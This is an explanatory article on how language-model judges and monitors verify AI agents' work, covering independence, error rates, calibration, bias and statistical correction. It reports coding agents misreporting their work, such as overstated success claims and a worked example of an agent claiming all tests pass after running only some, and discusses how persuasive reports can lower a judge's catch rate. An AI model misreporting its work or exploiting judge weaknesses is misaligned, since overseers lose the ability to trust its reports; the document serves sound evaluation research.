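# How far language models can independently verify the work of the AI agents they supervise

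## What a judge does, and what would make it independent

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or change a database, so it can carry out a task for someone and report back at the end. Developers rarely follow each step a coding agent takes, and often rely mainly on its final report to learn what happened. Many now use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether the work is correct, safe or finished. Researchers also use the terms evaluator, verifier, reviewer, grader, monitor and supervisor, mostly to mean the same thing.

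*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found that 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. Of 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. A false report does not always mean the work is faulty, since an agent can fix a bug and then misdescribe the fix. But a judge that simply believes the report adds nothing to it, so the central question about judges is whether their approval carries information beyond the agent's own account.

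Researchers already use judges to compare models on benchmarks, and developers use judges' verdicts as rewards in training and to filter machine-written training data (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). Judges also review code, and coding assistants now come with tools for review by a different model (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). Other judges supervise agents while they work. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a feature of the coding agent Codex, a reviewer agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works.

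### One bug fix, from request to verdict

In an invented example, an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer enters a discount code twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The shop's code comes with 140 tests, small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the right answer. The agent opens the file that computes prices, changes one function and runs the 12 tests in the pricing folder, which all pass. It then writes: "I fixed the discount bug. All tests pass." But it never ran the other 128 tests, and two that cover refunds now fail because refunds depend on the function it changed.

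All of this happens in one session, a conversation in which the model can read the earlier text when it produces the next part. The software around the agent keeps a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Here the transcript contains the command that ran the pricing folder, the line showing 12 passes, and the closing message.

The transcript differs from the final state, which is the files, database entries and settings as they stand when the agent stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the shop, the final state includes broken refunds that don't appear in the transcript.

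Next, a program assembles the judge's input, which might be the closing message alone, the message plus the changed lines of code, the whole transcript, or a shortened version of the transcript. A judge with only the closing message has nothing to check it against. A judge with the transcript could detect that the test command named a single folder, which is a reason for doubt but would not establish that refunds had broken. To find that out, the judge would have to work through the code correctly or, if it has the tools, run the remaining tests.

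The judge then returns a verdict, such as accept or reject, usually with a reason, and something acts on it. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar, real arrangement, the /goal command in its coding agent Claude Code. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns one of three verdicts. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude continues working with the judge's reason as guidance. "Met" ends the goal and records it as achieved, and "impossible" ends it and records a failure. This judge cannot run commands or open files, so the documentation advises users to pick a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate and to state how Claude should prove it. In the shop, a judge given the condition "all tests pass" might mistake 12 passes for 140. Naming the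 exact command that runs the full set makes that mistake less likely.

### Surface form and substance

The surface form of a piece of work consists of features that can change without making it more or less correct, such as its tone, its length and how confident it sounds. Its substance is the set of facts that decide whether the work is correct or safe. Two tests distinguish a judge that responds to substance from one that responds to surface form.

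In the wording test, the shop's code stays broken, but the agent sounds less sure of itself: "I think that's the discount bug fixed. As far as I can see, all tests pass." The claims and files are the same, so a sound verdict is still to reject. In the fact test, the agent's message is the original confident one, word for word, but the agent has repaired the function properly and all 140 tests pass. A sound verdict now changes from reject to accept. A judge has to pass both tests, because one that rejects everything would pass the wording test and still be useless.

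The fact test also shows a limit that has nothing to do with how clever the judge is. You and colleagues write a judge that only reads as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work as the judge receives it, C is the accompanying context, such as instructions or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Suppose the judge receives only the closing message. The broken shop and the repaired shop then yield the same x and C, so J returns the same verdict for both and is wrong about one. If the model's output varies from run to run, the spread of verdicts is still the same for both shops. A stronger model given the same input could not tell the two apart either.

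An earlier version of the survey (You et al., January 2026) made the point more harshly, saying that judges that only read assess how correct a response looks. That goes too far for a judge with a full transcript, because the text of a test command is evidence about what the agent did. Such a judge can assess the substance of the agent's work, but only the part recorded in the transcript.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

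We need ground truth to tell whether a verdict is right. Ground truth is the best available answer to whether the work was correct, obtained without the judge under test. In the shop example, ground truth could be a run of all 140 tests, together with an engineer's check that the tests cover the discount bug. Comparing an accept-or-reject verdict with ground truth gives one of four outcomes. The numbers here are invented, for 100 runs of which 30 were faulty.

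| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work (70 runs) | Correct acceptance: 63 | False rejection: 7 |
| Faulty work (30 runs) | Miss: 12 | Catch: 18 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty work that the judge rejects, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Papers that treat correct work as the positive class call the catch rate specificity or the true negative rate. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct work that the judge rejects, here 7 of 70, or 10%. The rejection rate is the share of all work that the judge rejects, here 25 of 100, or 25%.

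Of the three, only the rejection rate can be measured without ground truth, and we can learn very little from it alone. A judge that rejected a quarter of all work at random would have the same 25% rejection rate as the judge in the table, but on average it would catch only 25% of the faulty work and reject 25% of the correct work, and 30% of the work it approved would still be faulty. Of the 75 runs that the judge in the table approves, 12 (16%) are faulty. Its approval is evidence that work is correct because its catch rate is higher than its false-rejection rate. When the two rates are equal, as they are for the random judge, approval provides no evidence about whether the work is correct.

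Reporting only one of the two error rates can mislead. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from plain-language specifications for 291 tasks. The checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected an implementation that met the specification on 15% to 27%. GPT-5.6-sol's checks caught violations on eight percentage points more of the tasks than GLM-5.3's, but also raised false alarms on eight points more. The two models' checks avoided both errors on about the same share of tasks. These agents wrote tests rather than giving verdicts, but the same trade-off applies to a judge.

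### Four senses of independence

People who call a judge independent may mean any of four things, and a system can have one of them without the rest.

A judge may run in a **fresh session**, where it can't read the conversation in which the agent did the work. The grader in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a feature that scores an agent's output against a written list of criteria, has its own context window (the text a model can read at one time). Anthropic says this is meant to keep the agent's implementation choices from influencing the grader. In the shop, a judge in a fresh session would not see the agent justify running only the pricing tests, but it might also miss the one line that reveals the shortcut.

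A judge may be a **different model**, preferably from a different developer, in the hope that it makes different mistakes. Song cautions that a different model does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. It also does not guarantee better information. Claude Code's /goal judge, for example, can be a different model from the one doing the work, but it reads only the same conversation.

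A judge's independence also depends on having **evidence that the agent did not write or select**. An agent passing tests it wrote itself is only weak evidence that its work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software feature by feature, the work passed hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own final tests had passed, and 47.9% of the time when they had failed. That comparison covers 161 groups of runs, each at the same stage of the same task.

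Selection is easier to overlook. The shop's agent did not write the 12 tests or their output, but it chose which tests to run, and that was enough to make a false claim look sound. A worked example from Anthropic has a milder form of the same problem. One model writes a short brief, with quotations, on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. A grader then fetches every cited page, looks for the quoted words and checks that they support the claim. This grader would catch an invented quotation. But the writer still chose the sources, and the grader does not fetch pages the writer left out, although a seven-item checklist helps expose gaps in coverage.

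The surest way to avoid both problems is a direct check, which is a fixed program, such as a test, a database query or a proof checker, that settles a question without a language model's judgement. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that direct checks do not guarantee correctness, but they supply evidence beyond the agent's wording.

Finally, a judge may have **authority that the agent cannot override**. If the shop's agent can merge its change whatever the verdict, or can edit the judge's instructions, even a correct rejection doesn't protect anyone. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a denial stops the action. The user can approve one retry, which also goes through review. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* gives no language model the authority to pass work. Six model roles propose claims and checks and examine the results, but a fixed program computes every verdict. Authority does not make a verdict more accurate,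 so a judge that can block any change but never detects a fault would still let everything through.

Song divides independence differently, into context, temporal, structural and model independence. Context independence corresponds to using a fresh session, and model independence to using a different model. Temporal independence means a single review with no memory of earlier rounds, which a fresh session also provides if nobody passes in the earlier findings. Structural independence means that the reviewer is not subordinate to the model whose work it reviews, which is similar to authority. None of the four covers where the evidence comes from. Song also adds a modifier, information restriction, which withholds the original request from the reviewer, but this only removes evidence.

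### What engineers and auditors mean by independence

Software engineers defined independent checking long before language models existed. IEEE (2005), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, set out three parameters in its verification standard 1012-2004. Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or first test any they share with the developers. Managerial independence requires a separate organisation that chooses what to test and reports its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget for the checking. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, and NASA's current guidance on independent verification, *SWE-141*, uses the same three parameters.

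By this standard, a fresh session and a different model together provide only part of technical independence, the "fresh viewpoint". Technical independence also includes the freedom to decide what to test, which the shop's judge lacks if it sees only the 12 tests that the agent ran. IEEE also describes a weaker form, in which the developer's own organisation supplies the reviewers, and warns that they may miss errors because they share the assumptions that hid those errors from the developers. Two copies of one model in separate sessions have much the same problem. Computing time is a rough counterpart to the budget, since a judge that runs out of it after 40 tests cannot vouch for 140.

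*AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained second-hand. Auditors may use information that the company produced, but they have to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them. The results the shop's agent showed were accurate but incomplete, since it showed only 12. Asking the company's staff is never sufficient by itself, and adding more evidence of the same poor kind doesn't help. By that rule, agreement among three judges who read the same closing message doesn't make up for the message's weakness as evidence. The standard also lists reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats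 a procedure that the company's staff carried out, which for the shop means running all 140 tests.

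## Measuring how often a judge is wrong

A judge's rejection rate is easy to collect, but it can differ widely from the share of work that is faulty. Suppose the online shop now sends every change its agents make to a judge, and the judge rejects 3% of them. The share of changes that are faulty could just as well be 2% or 22%, and collecting more verdicts won't show which figure is right.

### What a rejection rate leaves open

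Let d be the share of all work that is faulty, c the judge's catch rate and f its false-rejection rate. The judge rejects a share c of the faulty work, which contributes dc to the total, and a share f of the correct work, which contributes (1 − d)f. The rejection rate R is therefore:

R = dc + (1 − d)f

Rearranging gives R − f = d(c − f) and, as long as c and f differ:

d = (R − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the shop's engineers know that the judge rejects 1% of correct changes. With R = 3% and f = 1%, the numerator is 2 percentage points, so the answer depends only on the catch rate.

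| Catch rate (c) | Share of all changes that are faulty (d) | Share of approved changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 2% | 0.2% |
| 30% | about 7% | 5% |
| 10% | about 22% | 21% |

In the bottom row, one in five approved changes is faulty, yet the developer sees the same 3% as in the top row. A quality gate that never rejects anything is an extreme case, because an R of zero can mean either that the work had no faults or that the judge caught none of them.

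When c equals f, the formula for R becomes R = f. R is then the same whatever share of the work is faulty, so it can't be used to estimate d. Estimates of d are already unreliable when c and f are close. With c at 12% and f at 10%, the denominator is only 2 percentage points, so an error of half a point in R moves the estimate of d by 25 points.

A weak judge also makes a rise in faulty work look smaller than it is. If a judge rejects 25% of faulty work (c) and 4% of sound work (f), it rejects about 5% of all work when 5% is faulty (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.04) and about 10% when 30% is faulty. A team with 100 runs a week would see rejections rise from five to ten and might attribute the increase to a bad week, although faulty work had become six times as common and now made up a quarter of everything the judge approved.

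### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured similar rates. The researchers had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling every item of feedback from six of the models. They marked an item as invalid if its suggestion was wrong or if it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

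Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Even after badly formatted verdicts were repaired, all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, more than any other judge.

One of two remedies Jain and colleagues tried was a minority veto, in which the panel rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid items, against 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. Its estimate of how much of a model's feedback was valid was never off by more than 2.8 percentage points, whereas the worst single judge was off by 17.6. The estimate is accurate largely because false rejections make up for missed faults. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.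 With the catch and acceptance rates above, the panel would reject about 6.5% of all items, which is nearly the right total, but almost two-thirds of the rejected items would be valid. The veto is therefore much more useful for comparing models than for deciding which piece of feedback to withhold.

The other remedy was a regression. For each pairing of a writer and a judge, it treats the share of feedback that the judge accepts as the sum of valid items rightly accepted and invalid items wrongly accepted, which is the formula for R rearranged. The 14 writers and 14 judges give 196 shares from which to estimate 42 unknowns, and the human labels constrain the solution. The largest error was 15.8 points without any labels and 1.2 points with labels for five of the models. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge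 that in practice the rates could vary with the writer, the difficulty of the problem and the kind of error.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs written as code. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but rejected about 22% of the correct designs. If 5% of designs were faulty, judges like these would reject about a quarter of all designs, and four in five of those rejections would be mistakes. A catch rate measured on student feedback therefore does not predict how well a judge will review chip designs.

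A judge can also match human evaluators on some criteria but not others. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models and six Rwandan clinicians score answers to community health workers' questions on 11 criteria, each on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met that standard on four criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight.

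Virtually all the judges gave every answer full marks on the potential for demographic bias. None identified any bias in roughly 3,000 answers, though the clinicians did in some. A judge that always gives full marks has a catch rate and a false-rejection rate of zero on that criterion, so c = f again, and a good mark is no evidence that an answer is unbiased. The clinicians' scores are not perfect ground truth, since they came from discussion between raters and the clinicians tended to favour answers written by other clinicians. But even if the clinicians were wrong about a particular answer, a constant score can't separate biased answers from unbiased ones. All five judges used the same simple prompt, and Williams and colleagues think that adding local guidelines and worked examples might bring the judges' scores closer to the clinicians'.

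### What the usual measures can hide

Papers on judges seldom report c and f side by side. The measures they use instead each leave something out.

**Raw agreement** is the share of verdicts that match ground truth. It can look good when faults are rare, even if the judge misses most of them. With 7.5% of items faulty, a judge with c = 25% and f = 4% agrees with the experts on about 91% of items, while a program that accepts everything agrees on 92.5%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that high agreement doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a model's average score. A judge that agrees with ground truth 85% of the time can still estimate that score as much as 15 points too high or too low.

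**Balanced accuracy** avoids the problem of rare faults by averaging the catch rate and the share of correct work accepted. But judges with very different error rates can have the same average. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared how well judges detect answers that contradict their source text or go beyond it. Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and rejected 3.2% of the sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and rejected 28.8%. If 5% of answers were faulty, Perplexity Decider would reject about 6% of all answers and gpt-6-sol about 32%.

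**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept its own overall rejection rate but chose which items to reject at random. The program that accepts everything gets a kappa of zero, as it should. But kappa also depends on how common faults are. A judge that catches 60% of faults (c) and rejects 10% of correct work (f) has a kappa of 0.53 when 30% of the work is faulty and 0.21 when 3% is. Two judges that tend to make opposite errors can also get the same kappa. When half the work is faulty, kappa equals c − f, so the judge above gets 0.5, and so does one that catches 90% of faults and rejects 40% of correct work.

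**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to judges that return a score rather than only a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means no better than chance. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores changes AUROC, because it depends only on their order. If a judge scores correct work between 0.95 and 0.99 and faulty work between 0.90 and 0.94, its AUROC is 1, but a system that accepts any score above 0.5 would accept all the faulty work.

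**Repeatability** is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same work again. In the Rwandan study, repeated runs of the same model agreed with an average kappa of 0.90 (weighted to penalise large differences more). Different models agreed with one another at 0.53, but a model and a clinician agreed at an average of only 0.22. A judge of customer-service agents could likewise be repeatable and still often wrong, and so could a panel of judges with the same blind spot.

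**Abstention**, when a judge returns no usable verdict, can affect measured error rates. About 9.7% of the verdicts in the study by Jain and colleagues were missing, mostly because the output didn't match the required format. Repairs reduced that to 3.5% and cut the largest error of a simple majority vote from 14.8 to 4.8 points, without any change in the judges' opinions. Suppose a judge reviews 100 faulty changes, catches 45, misses 15 and gives no verdict on 40. Its catch rate is 75% if we count only the verdicts it gave, but 45% if work without a verdict goes through. Dorner and colleagues point out that if a judge tends to abstain on items where the model under evaluation does badly (or well), leaving those items out biases that model's score.

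### When a judge states its confidence

Some judges report a confidence along with the verdict, and a team might accept confident verdicts automatically and send the rest to a person. This requires calibration, meaning that verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping verdicts by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

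*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, and when asked how confident it was, it had an expected calibration error of 39 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4%, with an error of 12 points by the same method. GPT-4o's error rose to 45 points when its confidence was taken from the probability it assigned to its answer, and to 47 when it was taken from the share of matching answers over ten attempts. Like repeatability, agreement across ten attempts doesn't show that a judge is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

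The models in that study are old now, but newer ones are still overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested gpt-6-sol and five cheaper decision models on 9,852 items covering five kinds of false or inconsistent content. The decision models return a probability for each possible verdict, without an explanation. They were overconfident, and the GPT-6 models were more so. Confidence was only moderately good at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, but it was still somewhat informative. When the strongest decision model passed its least confident cases to other decision models, balanced accuracy improved by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of content. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose how many cases to pass on using the same items they used to measure the improvement.

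A team can correct overconfidence by fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to the observed share of right verdicts, but a curve fitted on one kind of task may not work on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and coding. Most of the judges were small open models, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the eight main judges, one common type of curve did worse than no correction in 34% of cases when applied to a new task. A simpler curve fitted to 16 labelled items from the new task did worse than no correction in only 9%. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled items alone.

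### Finding the two rates

The direct way to estimate c and f is to draw runs at random, have experts label them, and compare the labels with the verdicts. When faults are rare, this wastes most of the experts' effort. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 faulty runs. If 5% of runs are faulty, experts would have to label about 1,900 runs to find that many.

Sampling by verdict, for example 50 rejected runs and 50 approved ones, takes less labelling, but the results then need weighting. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of all runs, and experts find faults in 40 of the 50 rejected runs and 2 of the 50 approved ones. Counting the sample directly gives a catch rate of 40 out of 42, or 95%. But approved runs are 19 times as common as rejected ones. Faulty runs that the judge rejected make up 4% of all runs (80% of 5%), and faulty runs that it approved make up 3.8% (4%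 of 95%), so the catch rate is about 51%. This estimate depends heavily on the two missed faults, which is a reason to label more of the approved runs.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, used both kinds of sample. In a set of 100 runs, its judge flagged all 57 that the experts unanimously called violations. It also flagged nine of the 26 runs that most of the experts considered acceptable, but one or two experts had also seen a violation in eight of those nine, so much of the judge's apparent error was on runs the experts disagreed about. The developers had access to this set while building the judge, so they had experts label another 100 runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. The experts did not see the judge's verdicts, and the developers weighted the results to match the wider population. The experts confirmed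 36 of the 50 flagged runs.

(*ScopeBench* treats a violation as the positive result, so its "specificity" of 65.4% is the share of acceptable runs that the judge cleared, not the catch rate.)

A judge that catches 57 out of 57 faults may still miss others. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3/n, the largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. This limit is about 5% for 57 faults and 10% for 30, and showing that a judge misses no more than 1% takes about 300 faults without a miss. The test faults also have to resemble those the judge will be used to detect, and the 57 unanimous violations were presumably the clearer ones.

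Researchers often insert errors on purpose so that they know the right verdict without asking an expert. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) copies correct runs of a medical agent and puts a single error into one step of each copy. In 60 copies the agent uses another real patient's record number, and in 18 it orders a dose of potassium or magnesium ten times too large or too small. If the agent's final answer mentions the altered value, the researchers change it there too, so that the judge can't detect the error just by spotting a mismatch. None of the 18 dose errors changed the final answer, so a judge that saw only the answer could not have detected them.

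The judges score the original runs as well as the altered ones, which gives a false-rejection rate. The study adds 60 copies with harmless edits, such as a reordered field or an extra zero after a decimal, to check that judges react to errors and not to any edit. Because the groups are small, the results for any one kind of fault are imprecise. A judge that caught all 18 dose errors could still have a true miss rate of about 17%.

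A judge can reject a claim for a defect other than the planted fault, so *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests ways of checking research claims, counts identified faults separately from correct verdicts. A fixed program found all 553 planted faults in recorded evidence. A language model with the same evidence found 342 (62%), and one that also had a calculator found 319 (58%). Missing information can't explain these misses, since the program needed only the same evidence.

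The bigger danger is that planted faults are easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* tested reviewers on the same hardware designs with both planted faults, which were small mutations such as a swapped operator, and real bugs that language models had introduced while writing the code. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted faults and 28 of 504 real ones, so a test with only planted faults would have given about a third of the real miss rate. One likely reason is that a mutation changes a single visible symbol, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The reviewers rejected correct designs at nearly the same rate in both tests (21% and 22%).

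Errors in the ground truth can distort the rates just as badly. Before the researchers audited the simulations that decided which designs were faulty, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. Many of those apparent misses came from errors in the simulations.

### Correcting the count

Once a team has estimates of c and f, it can put them into d = (R − f) / (c − f) and get an estimate of the faulty share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and write it in terms of θ, the share of work that is correct:

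θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of work the judge accepts, q₀ is the catch rate, and q₁ is the share of correct work the judge accepts. Since θ = 1 − d, replacing p with 1 − R, q₀ with c, and q₁ with 1 − f gives the formula for d. The correction requires c to be larger than f.

The estimate inherits uncertainty from three samples: the n items behind the rejection rate, the m₀ faulty items behind c, and the m₁ correct items behind f. Its variance is approximately:

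[R(1 − R)/n + d² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + (1 − d)² × f(1 − f)/m₁] / (c − f)²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples, such as adding one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each labelled group. Judging more work shrinks only the term with n, and the other two terms shrink only when more items are labelled. When the judge is weak, (c − f)² is small, so dividing by it makes the whole variance larger.

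Suppose the engineers in the shop, where R is 3%, label 100 faulty and 100 correct changes, and the judge rejects 30 of the faulty ones and one of the correct ones. The simple estimate of the faulty share is about 7%, but even with an unlimited number of verdicts the interval runs from zero to about 13%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from f, because most of the shop's work is correct and one false rejection in 100 is too few to estimate f precisely. If the engineers labelled 1,000 correct changes and the judge rejected ten, the interval would narrow to between 4% and 9%.

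In simulations with c = 70%, f = 10% and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected acceptance rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ. The corrected intervals also worked on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, but they averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish two models of similar quality.

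The correction still works if the share of faulty work changes after the labelling, as long as c and f stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that several other correction methods become biased in that situation. If c or f changes, this correction fails too, and engineers can't tell from the rejection rate alone. Suppose they measure c = 60% and f = 10% for a judge, and 30% of the work is faulty, so the judge rejects 25%. The agent then begins to write more persuasive reports, and c falls to 40%. The judge now rejects 19%, and engineers who still use the old value of c would estimate that 18% of the work is faulty, although the true share is still 30%.

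Changes in length, style or type of task can have this effect. One response is to estimate c and f separately for groups of similar work, such as short and long answers, and then combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose performance varies between groups. But each group needs its own labels, and grouping won't reveal a change that no one thought to group by. Labelling a fresh sample from time to time is more dependable.

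### How much labelling a judge can save

If experts have to label work anyway, a team could skip the judge and estimate the faulty share from the labels alone. This would have been the better choice for Chatbot Arena, where Lee and colleagues examined seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected estimate did not have less variance with any of them than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, the corrected estimate had less variance even when the judge was the small model GPT-4.1-mini.

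Dorner and colleagues asked how much labelling a judge could save under the best possible method. Their analysis covers estimators that combine a small random sample of labelled items with a large number of verdicts. One such method, prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's verdicts over all the items and then subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. In its optimal form, it gives the verdicts only as much weight as they deserve, so it never does worse than the labels alone. No unbiased method of this kind can stretch the labels by more than a factor of:

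1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and ground truth. The main theorem states that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with ground truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. The factor is then at most two, so a team that would need 1,000 labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts it collects.

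The saving is often much smaller. In terms of the rates used here, ρ² = d(1 − d)(c − f)² / (R(1 − R)). For a judge with c = 25% and f = 4%, and 7.5% of the work faulty, ρ² is about 0.06, and the judge saves about 60 labels in 1,000. The better judge with c = 60% and f = 10%, on work that is 30% faulty, saves about 280. In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that binary verdicts reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

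The theorem doesn't cover every judge. It assumes an unbiased estimate, labelled items drawn at random from the same population as the rest, and right-or-wrong scores from both the judge and the experts. A related result covers judges that return probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. Choosing the items to label more carefully can help somewhat. The most important condition is that the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the mistakes could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of twenty. That could happen where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The theorem also concerns only the estimate of an average. A judge that saves no labels is still worth having if it stops one dangerous change before it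 reaches customers.

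## What a judge can detect by reading

Judges miss some faults because they never receive the evidence. To test how well judges read, researchers therefore build cases whose input contains everything needed for a correct verdict, then change either the style of an answer (the wording test from the shop example) or its substance (the fact test).

### Same substance, different wording

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) applied the wording test to seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. Among the language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were common judges in 2024. The other five date from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

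Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question. The researchers then made one change to the prompt: they swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, rewrote one in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, added an invented citation, or told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts.

A changed verdict isn't always due to the alteration, because a judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same prompt again. Qwen3.8-27B did so about 9% of the time on one of the two sets of questions. The researchers therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated an excess:

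excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on plain repetition

If a judge changes 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% when the test is repeated without one, the excess is 6 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues called the excess a bias only when its entire 95% confidence interval was above 5 points.

By this measure, position bias has almost disappeared from language-model judges. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the two 2024 judges, but at most 6 points in any 2026 judge. None of the 2026 judges was biased by a claimed majority or by the name of a famous model. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 judges disfavoured them, and all five showed a bias when the better answer was padded. Emotional tone and citations affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones.

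The result for tone is hard to interpret. Both answers in that test reached the correct result and differed only in clarity and coherence, so a judge that changed its verdict was not accepting a false answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, as we would expect if some had damaged the answer. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so judges may have been right to turn against answers that included them.

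The eight decision models did worse. Each was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and tone and order biased all of them. A claimed majority produced an excess of 6 points in Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 points in Perplexity Decider and Clef, two decision models built on it. However, the decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, and a team can remove the order bias by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

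A test's results also depend on which answer is altered. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the invented citation was on the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A benchmark that put invented citations only on worse answers would have made these models look more accurate than they are.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested older judges with the JudgeBiasBench benchmark. It distinguishes bias from ordinary error. A judge is biased if it accepts a wrong square root because the answer sounds confident, but not if it accepts it because it can't do the arithmetic. For features of style, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove the feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They then measured how many originally right verdicts became wrong.

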